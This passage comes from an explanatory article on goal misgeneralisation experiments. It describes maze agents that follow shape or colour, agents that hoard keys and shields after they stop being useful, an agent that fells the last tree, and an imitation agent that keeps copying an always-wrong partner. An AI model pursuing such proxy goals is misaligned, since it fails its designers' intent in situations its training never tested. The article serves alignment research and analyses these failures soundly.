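An example with S as the identity, a target value of 2 and all values starting at zero shows how this produces the effects above. In the first stage, the goal is a red cross. Its value is 0, so the shortfall is 2. The goal has two features, so ‖φ‖² is 2 and each feature gains 2/2 = 1. The agent now values red and cross at 1 each.

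In the second stage, the goal is a red plus. The agent already values red at 1, so the red plus starts with a value of 1, leaving a shortfall of 1. Red and plus each gain 0.5, which brings red to 1.5 and plus to 0.5. Cross stays at 1 because this stage doesn't affect it. An agent trained on the red plus alone would value both red and plus at 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of red cross | Value of red plus |
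|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red plus only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both goals together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |

The early preference for crosses persists, the value of red, which both objects share, grows from 1 to 1.5, and plus gets only half the value it would have had on its own. The two-stage agent values the red cross more than the red plus, its most recent goal. When a maze contains both, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in 59% of episodes and the plus first in 36%. If the designers introduced the second stage to replace the first goal, this would be goal misgeneralisation, and mazes containing only a red plus would never reveal it.

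If the second goal had been a blue plus, which shares no feature with the red cross, the agent would have ended with a value of 1 for each of the four features, whichever goal it trained on first. This agrees with the finding that training order matters little when the goals share no features.

Brown and Young point out that the method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns only to the extent that an outcome surprises it. A dog that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and the weak value of plus in the example arises in the same way.

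### Fitting the model to the agents

Some features are easier to learn than others, so Brown and Young fitted S to the agents' choices. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all agents. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Black is probably weak because the walls are also black.

Shapes are thus stronger than colours on average, but the ranges overlap. If all values start at zero, the formula predicts that training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the shape and one third to the colour, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more to the colour. The agents' choices followed this pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

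Brown and Young measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities agree and grows as they differ. They compared their model with simplified versions of it. The order-blind version treats all the goals as if the agent had trained on them together, as in the last row of the example. The memoryless version considers only the last stage.

| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
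|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Order-blind | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Memoryless | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The memoryless version does much worse than the full model, which confirms that earlier training matters. But the order of training seems to matter very little. When fitted to all agents, the full model has an error 0.2166 lower than pure guessing, and only 0.0021 of that reduction, about 1%, comes from including order. Brown and Young accept that order explains a small part of the variation, and suggest their model may not yet fully capture its effect.

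Part of the reason may be that the average includes many agents for which order could hardly matter. Of the 96 agents trained in two stages without distractors, 48 had goals with no common feature and 8 had the same goal twice, leaving 40 whose goals shared exactly one feature. Accounting for order made a larger difference in the harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the model only to one-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones. It reduced the error by 0.0167. This is better evidence for the mechanism, since the model's parameters could not be adjusted to suit the two-stage agents.

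In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Brown and Young estimated how much error this assumption adds by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The lowest possible error was 0.1247 with one value per feature and 0.0921 with one value per object. So some agents respond to particular combinations, such as a red cross, in a way that separate values for red and cross can't reproduce. The assumption might add much more error in more complex settings, where goals don't divide neatly into features.

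Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed might have produced a different preference, so the result for any single agent, including the blue-diamond and red-diamond examples above, is uncertain. The averages are more reliable because they combine many agents with similar histories, but they still come from one small network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two training stages. Modern language models go through more stages, on much more varied tasks, and whether the same arithmetic applies to them is an open question.

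### Why colour in one maze and shape in the other?

Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. One obvious difference between the experiments is the size of the objects. Many of Langosco and colleagues' lines and gems were only one to four pixels in the image the agent received, so they had almost no recognisable shape. Brown and Young drew every cell at 16 by 16 pixels and did not shrink the picture. But size can't explain everything, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when the shapes were visible.

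The colour channels may explain some of the remaining results. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes are black, so the floor must be another colour. If the floor is white, then black, red and blue objects all appear in the green channel as dark shapes on a bright background. An agent that used that channel to find its red cross could not tell it from a blue one, so it would seem to prefer shape to colour. This is conjecture, but if it is right, both results follow from how the pictures encode colour.

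The answer also depends on which objects are compared. Langosco and colleagues tested one pair, while Brown and Young averaged over many. Brown and Young's fitted strengths imply that a study using only red and blue diamonds would have found colour stronger.

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to the inductive bias of the convolutional networks they used to process images. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), in which an image classifier was shown an object with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. The classifier matched the object by shape 68% of the time on images from psychology experiments and 97% of the time on photographs from the web. The strength of this bias varied greatly between seeds, although the networks classified images almost equally well. The maze agents' preferences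 also varied between agents of equal skill.

However, the classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so its bias may come from those photographs and not from the network's design. Other tests of networks trained on ImageNet had different results. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always identified the object by its shape, but the networks showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

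In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) report an experiment that is closer to the mazes. They trained image classifiers from scratch on data in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images where these cues disagreed. All three network designs relied mainly on colour, as they did across ten training runs with different initial weights. The researchers' explanation is that a rule about colour is simpler, in the sense of having a shorter description, than a rule about shape, and that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complex ones.

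That account fits the yellow gem result and Langosco and colleagues' expectation that agents learn whichever proxy is easiest, but not Brown and Young's result with crosses, unless something about their mazes made shape the simpler cue. One could test this by training agents in those mazes with several seeds each, changing only the colour of the floor.

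## Keys, shields and trees: pursuing a resource after it has stopped being useful

In the experiments described so far, the proxy was a place or a visible feature that happened to accompany the reward. An agent can also learn to pursue something that helps it get the reward, such as a key that opens a chest, and keep pursuing it when it no longer helps. Langosco and colleagues found this with keys in a maze, and Shah and colleagues found it with shields and trees in gridworlds.

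### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game called Heist into a maze of keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches, and the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the picture. The agent gets no reward for collecting keys, but if it reaches a chest while holding at least one, the chest opens, one key disappears and the agent gets a reward.

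The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules were the same in both, with each key opening one chest. An agent can use every key in a training level with 3 keys and 6 chests, but in a test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, three of the keys are worthless.

Matthew Barnett, who proposed this environment in 2019, predicted that an agent trained with scarce keys would learn to collect as many keys as possible. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key and would never need to look for them. The trained agent behaved much as he expected. On the test levels, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory and spent the rest of the episode doing so, leaving chests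 unopened.

An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to head for the inventory display in the corner, which shows keys it already holds, so this agent seems to be drawn to anything that looks like a key. The display probably caused little trouble in training because the agent soon used each key on a nearby chest. But trying to reach a picture is also a poor way to collect keys, so these episodes show some loss of skill as well as a wrong goal.

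Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The forum commenter adamShimi suggested that the goal might instead be to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with that goal would still open every chest it could, but later.

### What a late chest costs

The agent's return, meaning its total reward in an episode, was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Delay is unlikely to be the main reason. As in CoinRun, each step of delay takes 0.1% off a reward, so a reward of 1 after t steps is worth 0.999^t. For example, suppose a level has two chests and four keys:

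| Agent | First chest | Second chest | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the keys it needs | Step 20 | Step 40 | 0.980 + 0.961 = 1.941 |
| Collects all four keys before the last chest | Step 20 | Step 100 | 0.980 + 0.905 = 1.885 |
| Heads for the inventory after the first chest | Step 20 | Never | 0.980 |

The detour for useless keys lowers the total return by about 3%, while leaving a chest unopened lowers it by about half. A delay would have to last almost 700 steps to halve the value of a reward. If the return is undiscounted, delay doesn't lower it unless the episode runs out. As in the cheese mazes, training therefore does little to discourage detours.

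A large fall in return therefore suggests that the agent left chests unopened, but the test levels may also have offered less reward. With fewer chests, even a perfect agent has to walk further between them, and it may have fewer to open. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. The second would show how much reward was available. The version of the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* removes part of the problem by switching from 3 keys and 10 chests to 10 keys and 3 chests, so that at most three chests can be opened in either case.

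An agent can pursue keys even if they were never useful in its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model moving through a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of its attempts, perhaps because it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In Keys and Chests, the experimenters changed the mix of objects. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the episode length.

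The grid has 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent can hold up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and its shield count. It gains 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point in a collision unless it holds a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. On each turn a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun the monsters for long. In one recorded episode, an agent without a shield lost 4 points in three steps. It then picked up a shield, which destroyed a monster on the next step.

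The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes does well in training whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only while monsters are around. In a longer episode, a trained agent often destroys all the monsters, leaving a grid that the 25-step agent has rarely seen. The agent's own skill causes this distribution shift, and a less skilled agent would encounter it less often because it would leave some monsters alive.

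With the monsters gone, the 25-step agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically, picking up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. During training, the 100-step agent had encountered grids without monsters, which was apparently enough to teach it that shields are useless there.

The 25-step agent preferred shields even though its training, unlike the original CoinRun training, contained information that favoured the intended goal. The agent got a reward for each apple it ate and never got one for picking up a shield. But over 25 steps, a constant preference for shields reduces the total reward very little, so training did little to correct it.

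### Between two goals

The 25-step agent shifted somewhat from shields to apples once the monsters were gone, but less than the 200-step agent did. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of possible goals, from "prefer shields only when monsters are present" to "always prefer shields", and place the 25-step agent in the middle.

A result like this is hard to express as a yes-or-no verdict, because the agent's behaviour falls between the two ends of the spectrum, and how badly it does depends on where. The result is also an average. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight over 100 episodes each. The same average could come from eight agents with a moderate preference for shields, or from some that always preferred shields and others that had learned the intended goal. The maze experiments with coloured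 lines showed that agents with identical training can differ greatly, so the results for individual agents, including the two discarded, would be informative.

The 200-step agent provides a baseline that the Keys and Chests experiment lacked. It has the same network and training algorithm as the 25-step agent, and its training included the test conditions. Its score therefore shows what this kind of agent can achieve in the test, which the highest score on the training levels can't show. The random agent is a second baseline, for shields picked up by accident. It is less exact because a skilled agent crosses the grid to reach apples and may step on more or fewer shields than an agent that moves at random.

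The test still changes two things at once for the 25-step agent: the monsters have gone, and the episode has lasted longer than any in training. The extra length could matter if the network has a memory, because after 100 steps its contents might be unlike any in training. An experimenter could separate the two effects by starting the agent on a grid with no monsters and watching only its first 25 steps.

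Another possible explanation is that the agent collects shields as a precaution against more monsters. Monsters never come back in this game, but an agent whose episodes always ended after 25 steps had little chance to learn that, so stocking up might be the right choice. This explanation would fail if the agent kept heading for shields when it already held the maximum of ten.

The researchers had to adjust the experiment to produce the failure, so, like other designed examples, it gives little idea of how common the failure is. One of them later recalled that in an early version the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another version, the agent did not learn to plan its routes competently.

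### Felling the last tree

In all the experiments so far, training stopped before the test began. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stops learning and whose environment never resets. In their Tree Gridworld, the agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees, and it earns +1 for each tree it chops. Whenever there are fewer than ten trees, a new one may grow on a random empty square, with probability

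r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10))

where n is the number of trees left, r_min is one in a million and r_max is 0.3. Putting numbers into the formula shows why the last tree matters so much:

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that kept about nine trees standing could chop up to 288 trees in 1,000 steps. One that chopped as fast as possible would get the first ten, plus any that grew in the meantime, and then almost nothing. The intended goal is therefore to chop sustainably, which means chopping less when trees are scarce.

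Shah and colleagues ran a single policy in 256 copies of the environment and trained it on the experience from all of them. They describe four points in one randomly chosen run, and say that other runs showed the same pattern:

| Point in the run | What the policy does | Trees in most copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves at random and rarely chops a tree | 10 |
| B | Chops trees even when only one to three are left | Falling to none |
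| C | Mostly leaves the trees alone when one to three are left | Recovering |
| D | Holds back at one to six trees and chops readily at seven or more | 6 to 9 |

Reward rose until just before B, then fell to almost zero and stayed there for a long time before the agent learned to chop sustainably.

Until B, getting better at chopping had always increased the agent's reward. At A, most copies were full of trees and nothing could grow, so chopping more was an improvement. The table of growth rates suggests that in the next stage, too, the agent had little sign that it could chop too much. Going from nine trees to five reduces the growth rate by only about a fifth, while going from one to none nearly stops it. All the agent's experience was therefore consistent with goals ranging from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. As with the monsters, the agent's growing skill then took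 it into a situation where those goals lead to different behaviour.

Running 256 copies of the world probably helped the agent recover. In a single world with no trees, the next tree takes a million steps on average to appear. Across 256 treeless copies, one appears about every 3,900 steps, and the agent also kept gaining experience from the copies that still had trees. In other experiments, Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, so no tree could grow back once all were gone. The agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

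There is still little evidence from outside the original team. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) reports that Shah and colleagues released no code for this environment. It describes a rebuilt version of the game, in the style of Procgen, in which an agent started to learn. The full training run needed to replicate the deforestation had not yet been attempted.

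### Measuring the pull of the trees

The number of trees chopped is a poor measure of what a policy pursues, because an agent on a bare grid chops nothing however much trees attract it. Shah and colleagues therefore measured how strongly a policy goes for trees when a given number of them is present. They saved the policy at various points in training and put it in a grid with n trees for 200 steps. Every tree it chopped grew back immediately, which kept n constant. They then calculated its affinity for trees:

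affinity = (policy's reward − random policy's reward) / (greedy policy's reward − random policy's reward)

The greedy policy always goes for trees. If it chops 60 trees in 200 steps, the random policy 10 and the tested policy 35, the affinity is (35 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.5. An affinity of 0 means the tested policy chops no more trees than the random policy, and an affinity of 1 means it chops as fast as the greedy policy. A negative value would mean it avoids trees.

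Calculating the affinity separately for each number of trees, from one to ten, helps distinguish restraint from lost skill. At D, the policy had almost no affinity for trees when six or fewer were left, but the affinity rose sharply at seven. An agent that had forgotten how to chop would score near zero for every number of trees. An agent that could no longer reach distant trees might score low only when trees are scarce, but this agent had chopped the last few trees well enough at B. It most likely still had that ability at D but didn't use it when few trees were left.

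Shah and colleagues point out a weakness in the measure. An agent tends to chop nearby trees first, so the trees left in the real environment are usually further away than the randomly placed ones in the affinity test. A policy that chops a nearby tree in the test might not walk across the grid for a distant one.

### Had the agents simply finished learning too early?

One could object that the two gridworlds show only that partly trained agents make mistakes, not that the agents had learned a wrong goal. The 25-step agent would have learned when to stop collecting shields if it had trained for longer, and the tree agent did eventually learn to chop sustainably.

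The objection is weak for Monster Gridworld. Shah and colleagues trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. For the 25-step agent, that is at least 120 million episodes. It lacked experience of grids without monsters rather than more training, since the 100-step agent learned the intended behaviour when its episodes lasted long enough to include such grids. The 25-step agent's response to a grid without monsters hardly affects its training reward, so stable performance doesn't prove that the response would never change, but further training would put little pressure on it to do so.

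The objection correctly describes the Tree Gridworld agent, which was still learning at B and later corrected itself. But an agent that learns continually never finishes training. At every step, the next situation tests what it has learned so far, so a wrong goal can do harm before new experience corrects it. Whether the correction comes in time depends on the environment. When trees could never grow back, the agent made the same mistake and had no chance to learn from it.

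That reply answers the claim that more learning would have solved the problem, but it doesn't show that the agent had the wrong goal. An agent that wanted as many trees as possible over the long run, but didn't know that trees grow more slowly when few are left, would also have chopped the last one. The agent had little experience of scarcity before B, so ignorance is a serious rival explanation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the diagnosis depends on whether the agent was already capable of chopping sustainably after a little tuning. They list "chopping trees at a given speed" among its capabilities, which suggests that it could have slowed down. The long period of near-zero reward doesn't show that it lacked this ability, because the agent may have spent most of that time waiting for trees to grow rather than struggling to learn. A more direct test would copy the policy just before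 B and train it briefly on grids with only a few trees, where over-chopping soon reduces reward. If the copy learned to chop less much faster than a new agent did, it already had most of the skill it needed.

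## Following a misleading partner: a failure found without being designed

Most of the agents described so far failed in environments that researchers had built or altered to separate two goals. Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody set out to produce. Another group at the AI company DeepMind, the Cultural General Intelligence Team, had trained an agent to learn by imitating others, and noted in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) that it also copies incorrect demonstrations.

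### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a particular circular order, and can go round in either direction. A program picks the order at random for each episode and doesn't reveal it to the agent.

The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1. Each later sphere earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the sphere it just entered were its first, so either neighbour in the loop is a correct next step.

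Five spheres can form 12 different loops, so a random guess is right one time in 12. But the network has a memory, and at each step it receives the reward from the step before, so in principle the agent could find the order by trial and error, incurring a few penalties along the way. It could also watch a partner that already knows the order.

### Training an agent to imitate

During training, the agent shared its world with a scripted expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, not for following the bot, but following the bot was an easy way to make correct visits.

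The team wanted the agent to remember the order after the bot had gone, so at every step the bot had a small chance of disappearing or, if hidden, of returning. This chance ranged from 2 to 40 in 1,800, and each episode lasted 1,800 steps, so the bot disappeared or returned an average of 2 to 40 times per episode.

The team also added an auxiliary loss, an extra quantity for training to reduce while it increases reward. This loss measured the network's error in predicting the bot's position relative to the agent. It pushed the network to keep track of the bot, though not to follow it. Agents trained without the auxiliary loss ignored the bot and scored zero.

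To measure how much an agent gained from the bot, the team used this formula:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

CT stands for cultural transmission, and E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. CT is near 0 for an agent that doesn't use the bot, near 0.75 for one that follows it perfectly but remembers nothing, and near 1 for one that also remembers.

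Training automatically adjusted its difficulty to keep CT high. When CT rose above 0.85, the worlds became more varied and harder, and when it fell below 0.75, they became easier. In a small, empty world with four spheres and fixed difficulty, an agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to discover the order by itself, at which point CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising. The team was studying imitation, so for its main agent it avoided this last stage by keeping the tasks hard enough that copying always scored higher than acting independently.

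### A partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues tested the main agent with three kinds of partner: an expert, a bot that acts at random, and an "anti-expert" that always goes to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing 100 times in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner never disappeared.

The agent typically gets the order right at the first attempt when it is with an expert. With the anti-expert, it kept following as the penalties mounted and scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by moving at random or doing nothing.

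The rules of the game show how large the loss can be. In a flat, empty world of the same size, an expert bot scores about 23.5 per episode. The table gives calculated scores, not measured ones, for an agent that makes 23 visits:

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Visits in the correct order | 23 |
| Picks each next sphere at random | About −3 |
| Goes to a wrong sphere every time after the first | −21 |

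Obstacles slow the agent down, so the real gains and losses were probably smaller.

A score far below that of a random policy is evidence that the agent can still navigate. An agent that had lost this ability would enter few spheres and score near zero. To lose 20 points, an agent has to cross difficult ground and reach about 20 wrong spheres.

The low score alone doesn't prove that the agent was copying its partner, because a capable agent that visited spheres in any order would also score below zero, as the table shows. The comparison between partners is better evidence. In the same kind of world, the agent does well with the expert and very badly with the anti-expert. These worlds were larger than any in the agent's training, but that was true with both partners. The random bot is a weaker test because it presumably enters few spheres, so following it lowers the agent's score only slightly.

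The Cultural General Intelligence Team had more direct evidence of copying. In 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way in every loop it completed. In another test, a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating it alone. Shah and colleagues' description of the agent's behavioural goal, "imitate demonstration", therefore fits better than "stay close to the partner", which is too narrow.

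That description is still ambiguous, as the team acknowledges. The agent may remember a path through the world or the order of the spheres. Because the spheres stay still during an episode, both would produce the same behaviour. Moving the spheres when the bot disappears would show which one the agent remembers.

### The flipped view

Shah and colleagues also turned this agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. This control shows that an unfamiliar input can also make the agent break down. The breakdown looks quite different from following the anti-expert, because a stuck agent visits almost nothing and loses little reward.

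The control doesn't show that the agent could have done better with the anti-expert. Flipping the view disrupts the agent's perception, so it doesn't test whether an agent with normal perception can work out the order when its partner is no help. Removing the partner is a more relevant test.

### A wrong goal, or no alternative?

Shah and colleagues' capability condition is met only if the agent could have visited the spheres in the correct order, perhaps after a little tuning. Ideally, the agent would follow the anti-expert at first, then start exploring after receiving the penalty. Shah and colleagues argue that the agent could in principle detect its mistake, because it observes its own rewards.

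One full round with an anti-expert can give the agent enough information to work out the correct loop. Suppose the correct loop is A–B–C–D–E and the anti-expert goes round A–C–E–B–D. Each of the five steps in the wrong loop brings a penalty, which means that the two spheres it joins are not neighbours in the correct loop. Five spheres make ten pairs, so the five remaining pairs must form the correct loop.

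However, the agent seems to lack the skill to use that information. The team shows an episode without any bot, in which the agent fails to solve the task. The team's choice of agent also puts a rough limit on the solo score, because the version it analysed had an average CT of at least 0.80 on the training tasks. If the agent never outscores the expert, A_full and A_half are at most E, so CT is at most 1 − A_solo/E, and the agent's average solo score was at most about 20% of the expert's. The limit is looser if the agent sometimes outscores the bot, which is possible because the bot doesn't take the most efficient route.

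On this evidence, the agent may follow the anti-expert because it never learned to do anything else. Its training was designed to stop it from becoming independent. The agent may also have the right goal but a false belief about its partner. Every partner in training was nearly perfect, so an agent pursuing the correct order might treat any partner as a reliable guide to it.

But a lack of exploration skill can't explain the size of the loss, because the agent could have scored 0 or 1 by standing still. An agent that just couldn't find the order would have had no incentive to keep collecting penalties.

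In a more telling test by the same team, the bot visited the spheres correctly for 900 steps, then switched to a wrong route, and the agent followed it. By then the agent had already seen the correct order, so it had no need to explore. When the bot instead disappeared after 900 correct steps, the agent carried on correctly alone. So the agent that followed the wrong route already had the skill to continue correctly, without any tuning, but it still copied its partner.

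The team illustrates each of these cases with a single episode, although it measured the agent's memory over many more. The result also makes a false belief a less plausible explanation, because the agent would have to trust the latest demonstration over both its memory and its penalties. It might do so, since no partner became misleading during training. But an agent that always trusts its partner behaves the same as one whose goal is to copy its partner, and none of these tests can distinguish them.

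The agent therefore meets the capability condition when it has already seen the correct order. It is doubtful that it does when the partner misleads it from the start, as in Shah and colleagues' test. The agent from the small, empty world progressed from imitation to independent exploration, while agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres. This suggests that an agent that can imitate is closer to the missing skill than an untrained one. But the small world has only four spheres, so a guess there is right one time in three, and the main agent might need far more than a little tuning.

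It would help to know whether the network registers the penalties at all. The team found one neuron that indicates whether the partner is present and another that is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whatever reward it receives, but neither indicates whether the last visit was a mistake.

### Would more varied partners help?

The team proposed training the agent with a wider range of partners, including noisy experts and experts with different objectives, so that it would learn which partners to copy and when to explore alone. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), again reports that the agent copies wrong demonstrations, and still proposes varied partners without testing the idea. Shah and colleagues list the same remedy but warn that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety.

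Related experiments test only parts of the idea. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduced a gridworld version of the task. The learner shared its world with two experts and two bots that moved at random, and still did better than the agents used for comparison. However, ignoring a useless partner when a good one is available is probably easier than distrusting the only partner. Cook (2024) reports in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* that training which balances social with independent learning lets agents build on what earlier generations learned, a result relevant to exploring alone but not to recognising a bad guide.

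Training with misleading partners would at least give the agent a strong reason to change. Copying an anti-expert can lose it about 20 points per episode, whereas a detour in the cheese mazes barely reduced the reward. The agent would probably learn to stop following after a penalty or two. It might not learn to find the order, because agents without an expert learned to avoid the spheres. An agent that abandoned a bad partner and then did nothing would be safer than the current one, but it still wouldn't do what its designers wanted.

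### What a found failure says about frequency

DeepMind (2022), in its announcement of Shah and colleagues' work, calls this an example "that we didn't design". In Monster Gridworld, researchers adjusted the environment until the agent failed. Here, the Cultural General Intelligence Team chose its training methods for a different purpose, and the agent still learned to copy bad partners. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore arise even when researchers aren't looking for it.

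One case doesn't show how often agents fail this way. Researchers write about the agents that fail in an interesting way, and nobody has counted the similar agents that would have passed the same test. More of the experiment was designed than "found" suggests. The team deliberately kept copying more rewarding than independence during training, then tested the agent with an anti-expert, which is about as misleading as a partner can be. A more realistic test would use partners that are only sometimes wrong, and the agent might do much less harm with them.

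Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how often goal misgeneralisation occurs by changing features at test that never vary in training, then counting how many of the changes lead to it. The partner's reliability is one such feature for this agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues mention others; for example, the correct order stays the same throughout an episode. If an experimenter changed the order halfway through an episode, with no partner present, an agent pursuing reward should abandon the old loop after a few penalties, while one that repeats what it has seen would keep following it.

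## Rare situations that separate the goals, and training that seeks them out

Designers who suspect that an agent will copy bad partners can add bad partners to its training. But they can't foresee every feature that needs to vary. Broad training may still include, by chance, a few situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues investigate how rare these situations can be before an agent fails to learn from them in ordinary training. They also test training methods that search for such situations and repeat them.

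### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level can't discourage an agent from perfectly pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less than the maximum reward under the intended goal. If the shortfall can exceed an amount C, the level is C-distinguishing.

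In the corridor example, the level with the lamp in cell 5 is non-distinguishing, and the one with the lamp in cell 2 is distinguishing. A lamp in cell 4 is a less obvious case. The agent starts in cell 3 and touching the lamp ends the episode, so it can never reach cell 5. All policies are equally bad at the proxy goal of reaching cell 5, including one that stands still and misses the lamp, so the level counts as distinguishing. But an agent that walks right touches the lamp on its first step and gets the full reward. A distinguishing level therefore discourages some ways of pursuing the proxy goal, but not necessarily the one a particular agent has learned.

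In these terms, a distribution shift is a change in the mix of C-distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. The share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β at deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0 and most harmful when β is close to 1.

### What each training objective permits

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over the training levels, but training rarely reaches the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider every policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the maximum. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

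In their first theorem, they prove that when α is no larger than ε, some policy stays within the tolerance in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly at deployment. That policy's return at deployment falls short of the best possible return there by more than β × C.

The proof constructs this policy. In every level it does what is best for the proxy goal, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. For example, suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.8 and β = 0.9:

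| Stage | Share of distinguishing levels | Loss in each of them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | At most 1 | At most 0.01 |
| Deployment | 0.9 | More than 0.8 | More than 0.72 |

A designer who accepted any training result within 0.02 of the maximum could therefore end up with an agent that loses most of the reward when deployed. If α is at least 0.025, however, a policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.02 on average in training, so the designer would reject it.

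The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, which the theorem leaves out.

The alternative objective uses regret, the amount by which a policy's return in a level falls short of the best possible return there. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest average regret when an adversary chooses the mix of levels to make that policy's regret as high as possible. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible return at deployment.

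To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see the whole level. It could then in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix. With the numbers above, the loss at deployment is at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.72.

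This guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions, because an agent that already does well in every level also does well after the shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best possible return under every mix of levels must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. The practical question is whether training can produce such an agent, since keeping the loss below 0.02 in the worst level is much harder than doing so on average.

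The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the lamp is invisible and the agent has time to check only one end of the corridor. It must sometimes fail, so its worst-case regret can't reach zero. Minimising the worst case then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret in easier levels once that regret is below the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve.

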